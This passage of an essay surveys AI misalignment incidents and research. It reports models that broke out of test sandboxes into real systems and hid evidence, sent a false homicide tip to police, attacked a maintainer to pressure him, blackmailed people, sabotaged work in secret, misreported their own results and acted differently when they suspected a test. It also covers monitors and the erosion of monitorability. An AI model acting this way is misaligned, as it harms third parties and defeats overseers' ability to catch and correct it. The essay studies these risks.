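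Anthropic found four more incidents in its records. A partner had told Claude models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake, and the models broke into real systems. Anthropic reported that these models stuck to the exercises they had been given, never worked with other agents and "never attempted to conceal evidence". A case at OpenAI looks worse. OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, and investigators found that they had tried to hide what they had done, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

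Most of the actions described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) were smaller. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

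Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip to the Philadelphia police saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things or entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam.

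A screenwriter might hesitate to have a rogue AI commit such a pointless crime. The model apparently filled in the form just because the page had one. It wasn't protecting itself or gathering power. An agent built on the software OpenClaw had a clearer aim. After the volunteer who maintains a programming library rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

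All these cases favour the sordid stumble in one respect, because the models could do real harm before they were very good at hiding it. But none of the cases was a failed takeover, and nothing suggests that the models were pursuing a distant goal. Incident reports would also miss an AI that behaved well while waiting for a better moment, so even a long list of clumsy failures can't show that no such AI exists.

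### Awareness of being tested

Newer models have done better in some of these tests. Anthropic tested several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

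That could mean training had fixed the problem, or that the newer models had recognized the test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about which explanation better fits the improvement since Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in AISI's own tests, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

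A model's suspicion that it is being tested wouldn't matter if it behaved the same either way, as Anthropic intends. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where it treated a situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. They found strong signs of this in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company hardly says how the behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse.

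A small experiment gives part of an answer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) gave models a task with an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 for general use, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

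Suppose a model misbehaves half the time when it believes a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, testers will see it misbehave in 0.04 × 0.5 = 2% of them. In real use, if it never suspected a test, the rate would be 50%. No one has shown that any model behaves like this, but a low rate of misbehaviour in tests can't rule it out.

Suspecting that a situation isn't real doesn't always make models behave better. Mythos 5 attacked real people after reasoning that they weren't real. In 12 of its 20 runs on the introspection project, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs, compared with 4 of the other 8. A cunning AI would have behaved better when it suspected a test. These models seem to treat the thought that nothing is real sometimes as a reason to be careful and sometimes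 as permission to misbehave, which makes their behaviour hard to predict.

### Imitating fictional AIs

Language models learn from text that includes many stories about rogue AIs, and they may be copying those stories. In 2025 Alex Turner, who had complained about the debate over instrumental convergence, called this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. He worried that by writing so much about AIs betraying humans, people were teaching AIs that this is how AIs behave.

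Anthropic said it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. It also said newer models no longer behave this way. A company might prefer to blame the internet rather than its own methods, and the statement alone doesn't prove the cause.

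A controlled experiment provides better evidence. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained language models from scratch on text with different amounts of material about how AIs behave. Extra documents about misaligned AIs made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AIs had a larger effect, cutting the rate of misaligned actions from 45% to 9%. Further training to turn the models into assistants weakened these differences but didn't remove them. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters, so the effect on the largest models may be different.

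If models do imitate fiction, a real AI might act as foolishly as a fictional one. The blackmail scenario resembles a television plot, with a doomed machine, a guilty executive and a last-minute threat. In reality, threatening the man who is about to shut you down would probably convince him that he was right. An AI that learned Skynet's motives from films could also learn Skynet's tactics, and it would then give people the kind of warning that Goertzel's followers expect.

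There is little reason to hope that weaker AIs will act too early and be caught, because training rewards success. A model that learns by trial and error will soon drop tactics that fail, but a bad motive can survive as long as it doesn't lower the score. The internet also contains careful essays about treacherous turns, so a model that imitates a character from its training data could imitate a villain who waits for the right moment.

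Imitation also makes the decision rule less useful. A model playing a character does what that character would do next, whatever the chances of success. It might attempt something hopeless because it fits the scene, or miss an excellent opportunity because nothing in the conversation resembles a story about rogue AI.

### How people have responded to the warnings

The failures have changed what developers and testers do. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident. By October 1 it had resumed most of them, with tighter limits on internet access and people watching the runs live, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system Anthropic built that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. After the false police tip, Anthropic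 also cut off live internet access for all its internal tests. In September, because of the hacking incidents, it raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low," according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

That document also announced the release of a more capable model. The warnings led to better security and more monitoring, but they didn't stop companies from building stronger systems. That may be reasonable, given how little damage the incidents did, but it suggests that people would give up a profitable product only after a much worse failure.

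Some of the warnings also arrived late. Haiku sent its tip on July 18, Anthropic found out on September 28, and the police heard on October 7. Anthropic didn't discover one of the four hacking incidents, from January 2026, until August, even though it had already searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. The company then widened the search to about 481 million and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The seven-month delay did little harm, but an AI that was copying itself to other computers could do a lot of harm in that time.

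Developers can also learn the wrong lesson from a failure. Armstrong and his co-author warn in a footnote that adjusting an AI after every alarm until the alarms stopped would be disastrous, because it might produce an AI that no longer sets them off rather than a safe one. Peralice's results contain a small hint of this. Fable 5.2 at first looked almost unbelievably honest, and peralice assumed that the few runs marked as cheating were errors by the grading software. A closer look showed that the model had misreported some of the numbers in its own code.

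AISI's researchers expect such mistakes to become harder to spot. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracks the properties that let one AI catch another misbehaving, for example by reading the reasoning the other writes down as it works. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. If that continues, an AI could make mistakes as bad as Mythos 5's without anyone noticing.
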